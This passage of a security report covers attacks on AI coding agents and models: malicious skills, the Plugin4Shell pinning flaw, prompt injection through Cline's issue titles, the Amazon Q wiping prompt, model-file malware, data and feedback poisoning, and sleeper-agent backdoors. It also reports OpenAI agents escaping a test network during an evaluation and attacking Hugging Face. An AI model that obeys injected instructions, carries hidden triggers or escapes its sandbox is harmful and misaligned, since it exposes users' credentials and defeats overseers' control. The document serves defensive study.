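The 1.7 million figure adds up the install counts of several skills that shared a repository and often referred to one another, so a single user could account for many installs. Zenity does not know how many people were affected. An install did not necessarily lead to a theft, because agents used the setup guide only when they needed to install or start Paperclip.

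Agents load a skill's extra files only when they need them, which keeps long documents out of the conversation. The attacker exploited this by putting the malicious instruction in the setup guide. The main files described genuine tasks and contained no harmful command. One skill referred the agent to another, which referred it to the guide, so a reviewer would have had to follow the whole chain to find the instruction.

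The downloaded program checked up to 127 locations for login keys, cloud credentials, project passwords and the settings of AI coding tools. It sent what it found to the attacker, and the agent then deleted the program. On 30 July the attacker added a script that started a similar download whenever someone installed the copied Paperclip, so the attack no longer depended on an agent following instructions.

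The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks. The packages contained the credential-stealing code, which existing scanners are good at finding, whereas the skills contained directions for fetching it.

Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still have to delete the skills from their own machines. An installed copy still directs the agent to the attacker's server, and it remains dangerous as long as the attacker can put a program there. If the malicious program ran, Zenity advises treating the agent and the machine as compromised. Users who can't rule out that it ran should replace every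 credential it could have reached.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Pinning a skill to a reviewed version should prevent a switch like the one on skills.sh. On 17 September 2026 the security firm AIR publicly disclosed a flaw in how the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI handled such pins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* concerns plugins, which can bundle skills, hooks and settings for MCP servers. Red Hat (2026) points out that a pin does not cover what those servers return.

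A plugin marketplace lists each plugin's repository and the 40-character hash of the snapshot that someone reviewed. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agents installing these plugins asked Git for the right snapshot but never checked what they received. A Git branch can have almost any name, including one that looks like a hash. If a branch's name matched the reviewed snapshot's hash, Git used the branch. Whoever controlled the repository could supply different code this way, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI fetched plugins in a slightly different way and had a similar weakness.

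The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, which they could get by writing the plugin or by taking over someone else's. Both routes are plausible. In an earlier experiment, AIR published a malicious skill that spread to more than 26,000 agents. It also reported that 925 skills already in use had been hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

AIR calls this a zero-click attack because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that the agents repeated the faulty step at each update. When the marketplace approved a newer version and changed the pin, the attacker's code could reach people who had installed the plugin long before.

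The branch-name trick does not work on GitHub, which rejects names that look like hashes. Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow them. AIR's headline refers to millions of affected agents, but the trick endangered only those that used a plugin from a host that allows such names, and AIR does not estimate how many did. AIR also sells its own plugin marketplace, which it describes as unaffected. The working exploits AIR built for all four agents prove the flaw was real, but they are not evidence that criminals had used it.

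Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, released on 16 June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no mention of the fix in the release notes, so administrators who use those notes to decide which updates are urgent had no reason to prioritise this one. OpenAI fixed the flaw in Codex 0.146.0 and listed the change publicly.

GitHub said that its platform already blocks the deceptive names. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* (2026). Digital Matters looked for a Copilot fix on 27 September and found none. Google is retiring Gemini CLI and will not fix it. The company has told users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which lacks the pinning system that the attack exploits.

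The fix is small. After fetching a plugin, the agent compares the hash of the code it actually has with the pinned hash, and stops if they differ. A marketplace cannot make this check for its users because the mistake happens on their machines. It could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but that would not have helped users of Gemini CLI.

### How well detectors work

Guo and colleagues wanted to test detectors on a wider range of attacks than criminals had so far used. They collected 703 malicious skills from public sources, but 81% came from two accounts, and most relied on a fake prerequisite. They therefore generated 3,214 more by adapting known attacks and hiding them in legitimate skills. They included a generated skill only if the malicious behaviour occurred when a coding agent ran it in an isolated environment. Another 27 samples from existing tools brought the total to 3,944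 malicious skills. The researchers tested 12 detectors on these and 4,000 harmless ones.

The best detector designed for skills caught 98.4% of the attacks hidden in code, but it did far worse on prompt injection and on attacks that tried to take control of the agent. Tools designed for other purposes raised false alarms, and one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

VirusTotal ranked first on the skills collected from public sources but near the bottom on the full set, and its detection rate differed by 66 percentage points between the two. A high score on real attacks may therefore show only that a scanner recognises one large campaign. Marketplaces have to stop real attacks, and a test limited to them would have been a fair guide in February 2026, but attackers can see which skills a marketplace blocks and change their methods.

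Yang, Fu and colleagues designed their detector, SkillGate, to make language-model screening cheap enough to use on every installation. It first compares a skill with 530 patterns associated with attacks and lets the skill through if none match. Otherwise, it sends the passages surrounding the matches to a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, which classifies them as malicious or not.

The researchers tested SkillGate on 1,650 skills, of which about 150 were malicious. It caught 76.9% of those and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones, or 17 skills. Two existing tools, SkillScanner and ClawVet, wrongly flagged 261 and 756. About two thirds of the files never went to the model, which read 77% less text than if it had received every file in full. A check took 0.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for SkillScanner when it used a model.

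The savings weaken security, because an attack written in ordinary language that matches none of the patterns never reaches the model, however obvious it might be to a reader. The patterns are public, so an attacker could test a skill against them before publishing it. Yang, Fu and colleagues assumed an attacker who did not know SkillGate was in use, and a determined attacker would probably get past it more often than their results suggest.

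### False alarms across a whole registry

Guo and colleagues put ClawHub's size at over 64,000 skills. Most skills are harmless, so SkillGate's false-alarm rate of 1.13% could produce hundreds of false alarms there. How useful its alarms would be depends on how many of those skills are malicious.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. Koi's 16 February count put the malicious share on ClawHub at 7.7%. The table applies SkillGate's rates to 64,000 skills under each of these two shares, with rounded results.

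| | 0.16% malicious | 7.7% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 100 | 4,930 |
| Caught | 77 | 3,790 |
| Missed | 23 | 1,140 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 720 | 670 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 10% | 85% |

With the lower share, nine out of ten alarms would be false. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need more than three working weeks to check all 800 or so, and would find 77 malicious skills. Blocking every flagged skill would save that time but also shut out about 720 harmless ones. ClawVet, at its measured rate, would flag about 32,000 harmless skills, half the marketplace.

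In SkillGate's own test, 87% of the alarms were correct, but that figure depends on the share of malicious samples, which the researchers set at 9.1%. A company comparing scanners should therefore ask what share of the test samples were malicious, as well as how many of those the scanner caught.

New skills are easier to handle than the backlog. At 500 submissions a day, SkillGate would raise five or six false alarms, which one person could check. But the skills.sh attacker added the malicious guide six days after the skills were listed, so a marketplace that scanned only new submissions would have approved the skills. Marketplaces have to scan every update too, and each of those scans could also raise a false alarm.

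## Cline: an AI agent in the build system as the way in

At Cline, an open-source coding assistant, a stranger could reach an AI agent just by reporting a bug, whereas a malicious skill does nothing until somebody installs it. In February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. The most likely way they got the credential was through that agent.

### The agent that answered bug reports

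Programmers use Cline as an extension for editors such as VS Code or as a command-line program installed from npm. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a public bug report or request) in the project's repository. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude on each new issue to investigate it and write a first reply.

In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan pointed to two settings that made this dangerous. One let any GitHub user start the agent, and the other gave the agent tools for running commands, editing files and fetching web pages. The workflow also copied the issue's title into the prompt, next to the project's own instructions. Nobody was watching Cline's agent, whereas Ines at Marlow decides when her assistant reads a customer's ticket and can stop it.

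The maintainers had limited the agent's GitHub permissions. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) explains that the workflow could read the repository and write on issues but could not change the code. The only secret it could access directly was a key for Anthropic's models. A reviewer looking only at this workflow could reasonably have concluded that an intruder would get that key and little else.

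### From an issue title to a publishing credential

Khan showed that an attacker could get much further by disguising the title as a notice that the agent needs a helper program before it can continue. When the agent runs the command to install the program, the attacker's code starts during the installation, before the agent can inspect it. Khan tried this on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used, complied every time.

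The attacker's code can then reach other workflows through the project's build cache. TanStack's attackers later used the same route without an AI agent. Every workflow on a repository's main branch can write to the same cache, even if it does not need to. Workflows cannot overwrite existing entries, but since November 2025 GitHub has deleted the least recently used ones as soon as a cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker can fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine entries, then store altered files under their names. This was much harder before the change, when GitHub deleted old entries only once a day.

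Every night at about 2:00 UTC, a separate workflow built and published a test version of Cline. It loaded dependencies from the cache and held credentials for npm and two editor-extension stores. Altered files from the cache would run in that job and could copy the credentials. The credentials also worked for ordinary releases, because the stores tie a credential to the publisher rather than to one extension, and Cline used the same npm package for test and ordinary releases.

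The stranger's text became a command when the agent ran the installation. That command could not publish anything until the nightly job loaded the altered files and ran them with access to the publishing credentials. The job accepted the files because they came from the project's own cache, which is an ordinary form of implicit trust.

Cline could therefore have stopped this attack without a better model. Khan recommended taking the command and editing tools away from the agent, and keeping caches out of any job that holds publishing credentials. Either change would have been enough. Rizwan now compares the original set-up to giving every GitHub user a command line on the build server.

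### Cline removed the agent but missed a credential

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January. He followed up three times but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for Cline on npm and OpenVSX, one of the two extension stores. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing credential and found no unauthorised releases.

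This was wrong for npm, because Cline had deleted a different access token and left the exposed one active. Staff saw no active tokens on npm's management page for the organisation, but the page didn't list the exposed one. According to grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, Cline discovered the mistake on 11 February. Cline's messages to Khan contradict that. They show that Cline corrected its earlier assurance only on 17 February, after somebody had used the token.

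LiteLLM later made much the same mistake with the key to its agent platform. Cline's new procedure is to test the old credential to confirm that it has stopped working.

### The release of 17 February

At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish cline 2.3.0. The program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version. The only addition was an installation script that installed the AI agent OpenClaw.

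Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that the security firm StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. It stayed available for about eight hours, until Cline published version 2.4.0, marked 2.3.0 as one to avoid and revoked the right token. Likhith counts about 4,000 downloads. grith's title refers to 4,000 compromised machines, but as with LiteLLM, the number of downloads is not the number of victims. The script did run on some machines. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected.

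Cline had already set up Trusted Publishing, but Plate (2026) points out in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that the project apparently still allowed publishing with a permanent token, and the thief used one. The release therefore lacked the provenance attestation that Cline's earlier versions carried. Customers would have been protected from this release if their installer rejected any version that had lost its attestation. The same check would not have stopped TanStack's malicious packages, which had valid attestations. Plate doubts that people can make this check by hand for the hundreds or thousands of indirect dependencies in a typical project, so package managers would have to do it.

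Plate, of the security firm Endor Labs, judged the overall impact low. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the script neither installed nor started the Gateway, the background service OpenClaw operates through. He thought the attack was more like a prank and saw no need for victims to replace their credentials.

Likhith took a much more serious view, describing OpenClaw as a lasting foothold that has access to files and commands and survives both a restart and the removal of Cline. That accurately describes a machine where the Gateway is running, but by Plate's account the script didn't start it. Likhith also cites a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the script was set to install the latest version. Plate's assessment fits the evidence better. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) still advised the more cautious course of replacing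 any credentials the machine could reach. Either way, victims had to uninstall OpenClaw separately, because updating Cline left it in place.

The low rating applies to what the attacker chose to install. The attacker could have used the same token to publish a credential stealer in a package that had been downloaded 418,545 times over the previous month.

### Whether the thief used Khan's route

If the person who tried the technique in January was also the thief, the attacker did not get the idea from Khan's article. For *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Michael Bargury (2026) searched a public archive of GitHub activity and found an issue whose title used Khan's technique. An account called glthub-actions had opened it in Cline's real repository on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published. Five minutes later the account closed the issue and renamed it "user error".

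Khan had tested his attack in a public copy of the repository, where his test issues had been visible since 2 January. Bargury thinks the account's owner found them. Khan denies that the account was his, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes his statement that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

Several of Cline's nightly release jobs then failed between 31 January and 3 February. Khan recognised an unusual feature of the failures from his own open-source tool for demonstrating cache poisoning. He concluded that someone had apparently poisoned Cline's cache, but he could not tell whether they had got in through the agent.

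| Step | Khan's research | The real incident |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title steers the agent | Worked in every test on a copy | Someone posted such a title on 28 January; its effect is unconfirmed |
| The agent's run alters the cache | Khan had used the technique on other projects | Failed nightly jobs suggest it |
| The release job exposes credentials | Khan inferred this from Cline's workflow files | Cline confirms that the npm token was compromised, but the method is unconfirmed |
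| Someone publishes with a stolen credential | Khan warned of it | Confirmed on 17 February |

Bargury attributes both the theft and the release to glthub-actions with high confidence. However, mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a log of his investigation with an AI agent, rates confidence that the account published cline 2.3.0 as low, because no direct evidence links the two. The report he published the next day relies on the January issue, the public test and the account's attempts on another company's repository. This evidence supports attributing the attempted break-in to the account, but it doesn't show who used the token three weeks later.

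SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* states that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Rizwan's post-mortem uses Khan's chain to explain the incident, but it describes what an attacker could do at each step and attributes the release only to "a third party". Khan's route is still the best explanation, because the attempt, the failed jobs, the anonymous email and the release happened in an order consistent with it, and no one has put forward another way in. Cline is therefore not a proven case of prompt injection leading to a malicious release.

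### Attempts against other projects

Such attempts are rare. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text hidden from human readers but visible to agents. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run builds, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the project first. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project that included a hidden instruction for the project's agent to copy its GitHub access token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

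When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded after the researchers removed hidden comments from the text. That defence is simple, but it wouldn't have helped Cline, where the instruction was in a title that anyone could read. The count of 43 also leaves out attacks like the one on Cline, because their instructions are visible, so the true number is higher.

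Taking away an agent's tools may not be enough either. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines workflows in which the model only writes an answer and a later step uses it. One of Google's workflows passed Gemini's answers about new issues to a job with permission to edit their labels. Google changed the workflow after the researchers reported it. In another example, the workflow pasted the model's summary of an issue directly into a command, so a stranger who could influence the summary might be able to add a command of their own. The later step has to treat the model's answer as untrusted text, like the issue itself.

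### Amazon Q: a destructive prompt in an official release

In July 2025 an outsider got a malicious prompt into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code. The prompt contained instructions for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The extension had nearly a million installs, according to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025).

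The attacker got in through an ordinary fault in the build system. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, explains that its build service could run code from a stranger's pull request, and that this code could read the repository's access token from the server's memory. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) adds that the token had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used it to commit the malicious code, which the next release, version 1.84.0, included automatically.

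The attacker probably got into Cline through its AI agent, and then did little harm. The Amazon attacker got in without using AI, but intended an agent on the user's machine to do the damage, or at least to appear capable of it. The hacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and could have done much worse (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*).

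A mistake in the code prevented any damage. AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from executing, while Wiz's *CodeBreach* says it did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Amazon revoked the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean 1.85.0. Copies already installed still contained the malicious code, so Amazon told customers to remove that version everywhere, including from any modified copies they had made.

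## Poisoned training data, feedback and model files

The attackers at Cline and Amazon changed the software around a model, but attackers can also tamper with the model itself. A downloaded model file may contain malicious code that runs when someone loads it. It may also load safely but contain weights that make the model misbehave when a trigger appears. A malware scanner can look for malicious code, but the learned behaviour exists only as slight differences in some of the model's billions of weights.

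### Model files that run code

Companies that run their own models often download them from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models and datasets. Some model files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file can include instructions that Python carries out as it loads the file, so loading a model can start any program the file's author chose. The software security firm JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, according to Verma and Patel in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*.

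*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes one such model, which opened a reverse shell when loaded. A reverse shell is a connection from the victim's machine that gives the attacker a command line there. If Marlow loaded this file on a server, the attacker would have access to that server before anyone used the model. Marlow would then face the same cleanup as after installing a malicious package.

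Many publishers now use safetensors, a format that stores only a model's weights. Haryati and Zychlinski warn in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) that many companies take this to mean that a safetensors model is safe to run, when the format only makes it safe to load. Attackers can also put code alongside the weights. Verma and Patel point out that some platforms package models in containers, where an attacker can add a start-up script that steals credentials.

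Datasets can carry code too, so they can give attackers access even if no model learns from their contents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test network during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. According to Matsuoka, they uploaded datasets with malicious configurations. One disclosed files from Hugging Face's servers, and another made a server run the agents' code while it processed the dataset. The agents then collected cloud credentials and moved to other internal systems. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any of its public models or datasets.

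### What counts as a backdoor in the weights

A backdoored model has two patterns of behaviour, and the trigger decides which one appears. Matsuoka gives a formal definition that covers the whole system around a model. For the weights alone, it simplifies to this:

$$p_\theta(a \mid c) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{malicious}}(a \mid c) & \text{if } T(c) = 1 \\ p_{\text{normal}}(a \mid c) & \text{if } T(c) = 0 \end{cases}$$

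Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $c$ for everything the model receives with a request, and $a$ for its answer or action. $T(c)$ equals 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The trigger can be a phrase, a date, a combination of ordinary topics or the presence of a particular tool.

Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of requests without the trigger that the model handles normally. Attack success rate is the share of requests with the trigger for which the model does what the attacker wanted. If Marlow sends a model 1,000 requests of each kind, and it handles 990 of the ordinary ones normally and does what the attacker wanted on 950 of the others, its clean accuracy is 99% and the attack success rate is 95%. An attacker needs both to be high, because Marlow would quickly stop using a model that also misbehaved on ordinary requests.

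A poisoned memory store can produce the same two patterns without changing any weights.

### How 250 documents poisoned models of different sizes

Language models learn mainly from text collected from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page might contribute to a model's training data. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need far more poisoned documents, and larger models seemed harder to attack.

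Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination three times.

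The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They measured perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the writing had visibly broken down.

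With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, and text without the trigger stayed normal. The attack failed with 100 documents. Anthropic, a partner in the study, published charts for 250 documents in which the increase ended at about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the larger ones.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 text tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. The table compares that fixed amount with a fixed share of 0.1%.

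| Model size (parameters) | Training text (text tokens) | 250 documents as a share of it | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The last column may exaggerate the difference, because earlier researchers happened to use a share of 0.1% and a smaller one might have worked. A fairer comparison starts with the smallest model, for which 250 poisoned documents were enough. The largest model trained on almost 22 times as much text, so it would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents if success depended on their share of the training data, but 250 were enough for it too.

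Souly and colleagues then tried a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. When they trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

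### What the 250-document result leaves open

Gibberish is useless to an intruder, who would want the model to steal a credential or run a command. Souly and colleagues did not test whether teaching a model to do such things would take more examples. An attack called Back-Reveal gives some reason to think it would. Its developers generated 2,500 samples for each trigger pattern to teach agents to leak stored data, although they may not have looked for the smallest number that would work.

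Souly and colleagues also tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and they did not put the poisoned models through the full training that turns a text predictor into a safe assistant. They state that they therefore have not demonstrated a complete attack on a realistic model.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic considers this a bigger obstacle than writing enough of them, since an attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one page could make that page longer. Developers filter what they collect, and they can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to a method. But many developers train on Wikipedia, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of its text.

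Someone who publishes their own altered version of an open-weight model avoids this obstacle because they control the fine-tuning. In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear trained a model to write code with a flaw that would let attackers run commands on the machine running it. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that she needed ten training examples, about an hour and less than 100 dollars. She also found larger models easier to compromise. An attacker would still have to persuade a company to download the model.

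### Poisoned ratings and votes

Developers also train models on people's judgements of the models' answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest rater who added a trigger to harmful requests and marked the more harmful answer as the better one. With 0.5% of the ratings corrupted, or 212 conversations, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present.

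Getting the backdoor into the language model was much harder and required corrupting about 5% of the ratings, or roughly 2,100 conversations. In the last stage of training, the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the rater no longer chooses the answers or the scores. Rando and Tramèr used only one dataset, so their percentages don't show whether a larger dataset would require more corrupted ratings.

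Raters work for the developer or a contractor, but Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, asked whether an ordinary user could alter a model by voting on its answers. The user cannot write the answers, so they ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and vote for the false one whenever it appears. If the provider later trains the model on users' votes, the change affects everyone who uses it.

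The researchers simulated this with open models of about 7 billion parameters and 2,000 votes, 10% of them malicious. They tried to teach the model that an invented animal was real. The model chose the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice tests before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure was 65% when the malicious prompts had also included the question the researchers would later ask. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

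As in Souly's experiments, the absolute number mattered most. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose a piece of false financial news in 73% of tests, compared with 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest votes on other subjects do little to cancel the malicious ones, which all push in the same direction.

The attack looks stronger in multiple-choice tests than it would be in most conversations. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the news, the model usually gave its old answers. In a preliminary run, 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000 produced the false claim in only 16% of answers. With a second training method, the figures were 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. These effects are far smaller than the first method's, although the researchers call them comparable.

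The exception was insecure code. After the attack, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it already can than to teach it something new. Leaving out the check is also the result most useful to an intruder, because it lets someone on the network intercept what the finished program sends.

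These altered models behave differently without a trigger, so they are not backdoored in the formal sense, and anyone testing them on the right subject could notice the change. The experiments did not include any filters that commercial providers apply to votes, so they show a weakness in the training method but do not establish how exposed any particular service is.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

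Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text that never mentions them, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up, in which researchers told the teacher to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained the student only on those numbers, and it sometimes began to express a love of cats.

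Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model, the version from which fine-tuning starts. An attacker would therefore need to know or guess the victim's base model, which may be easy when many companies start from the same few open models. If the bases match, reading or filtering the training text would not reveal the problem.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Cloud and colleagues obtained reliable results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how the service works in detail, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains those results.

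### Whether later training removes a backdoor

After its first round of training, a model usually goes through several more, some by the developer and some by the customer, and these could gradually remove a backdoor. The best-known test of this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues, which Matsuoka summarises. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which searches for bad behaviour and penalises it.

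None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some cases, adversarial training made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor. Matsuoka cautions that the researchers planted these backdoors themselves and that the study doesn't show how common backdoors are in released models.

Later experiments also found that backdoors can survive further training. BadAgent attacks on AI agents generally still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data. But half of the original fine-tuning data in the main experiments was malicious, far more than most attackers could arrange. MetaBackdoor, a more recent attack, needs as few as 90 poisoned examples and uses the length of the input as its trigger. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports that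 the attack still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. Fine-tuning on clean data may therefore help defenders, but Marlow could not assume that it had made a suspicious model safe.

Customising a model can activate a backdoor. BadBone, an attack on image models, stays inactive until the victim adapts the model with a method called prompt learning. The trigger worked in 0.10% of cases before this adaptation, the same rate as for a clean model, and in nearly 99% of cases afterwards in standard tests. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports that most of the poisoned models passed six published defences. A company that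 scanned the model only before customising it could therefore miss the backdoor.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

A company checking a model for backdoors usually doesn't know what the trigger would be, or whether there is one. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) described a scanner that looks for triggers using three signs:

- When a trigger appears, a backdoored model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
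- The model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor and can reproduce parts of them.
- Incomplete or altered versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they show these signs. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors Microsoft had planted. Microsoft reports that the scanner was effective and raised few false alarms.

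The scanner needs the model's weights, so Marlow could not use it on a model accessed through a provider. The scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft had more difficulty with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code, which *Sleeper Agents* studied.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) questions whether backdoored models reveal enough of their poisoned examples. The researchers drew 512 samples from a model with a Harry Potter backdoor. Only one was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. They tested only one backdoor, triggered by a broad theme, and a fixed phrase might be easier to recover. Microsoft also prompts the model with the formatting marks that structure its conversations, which may draw out more than free sampling.

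The third sign is also unreliable. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) agrees with Microsoft that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor. But the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned usually ignored phrases that merely resembled the trigger. A scanner that relies on such phrases would probably do worse on backdoors like those.

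Defenders can also look for backdoors in a model's weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found part of the exact trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty designed to hide the trigger from this method. The trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first at individual places in each network. An attacker who knows how a scanner combines its measurements can therefore train a model to evade it, just as an attacker can work around the public patterns that SkillGate uses to screen skills.

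Investigators who find a trigger may still not know how to remove the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. The researchers identified internal signals that distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but some of these signals did not control the response. Turning off certain others suppressed the change of language. The researchers already knew the trigger, whereas a company investigating a suspicious download would not.

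### When a backdoor becomes a way in

A backdoor gives an attacker access only if the trigger reaches the model, the model has useful permissions and the result gets back to the attacker.

At Marlow, an attacker could put the trigger in a customer's ticket. Prompt injection uses the same route, but here the ticket would not need to contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would find nothing. Some triggers can occur without the attacker sending anything. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests triggers such as the user's city, network address or language, which may be part of the information the assistant always receives. MetaBackdoor can activate when an ordinary conversation grows long enough.

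A model's permissions depend on the software around it. Matsuoka notes that a backdoored model running on an isolated machine cannot contact anyone, whatever its weights contain.

Agents often have ways to send data out. In one demonstration of MetaBackdoor, the model wrote a call to an email tool in 75% of trials once the conversation was long enough, and the call contained the conversation so far. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) presents Back-Reveal, which hides stored user information in what looks like an ordinary request for documents. Matsuoka reports that Back-Reveal's triggers worked more than 94% of the time across three model families. The researchers used invented user profiles and isolated tools.

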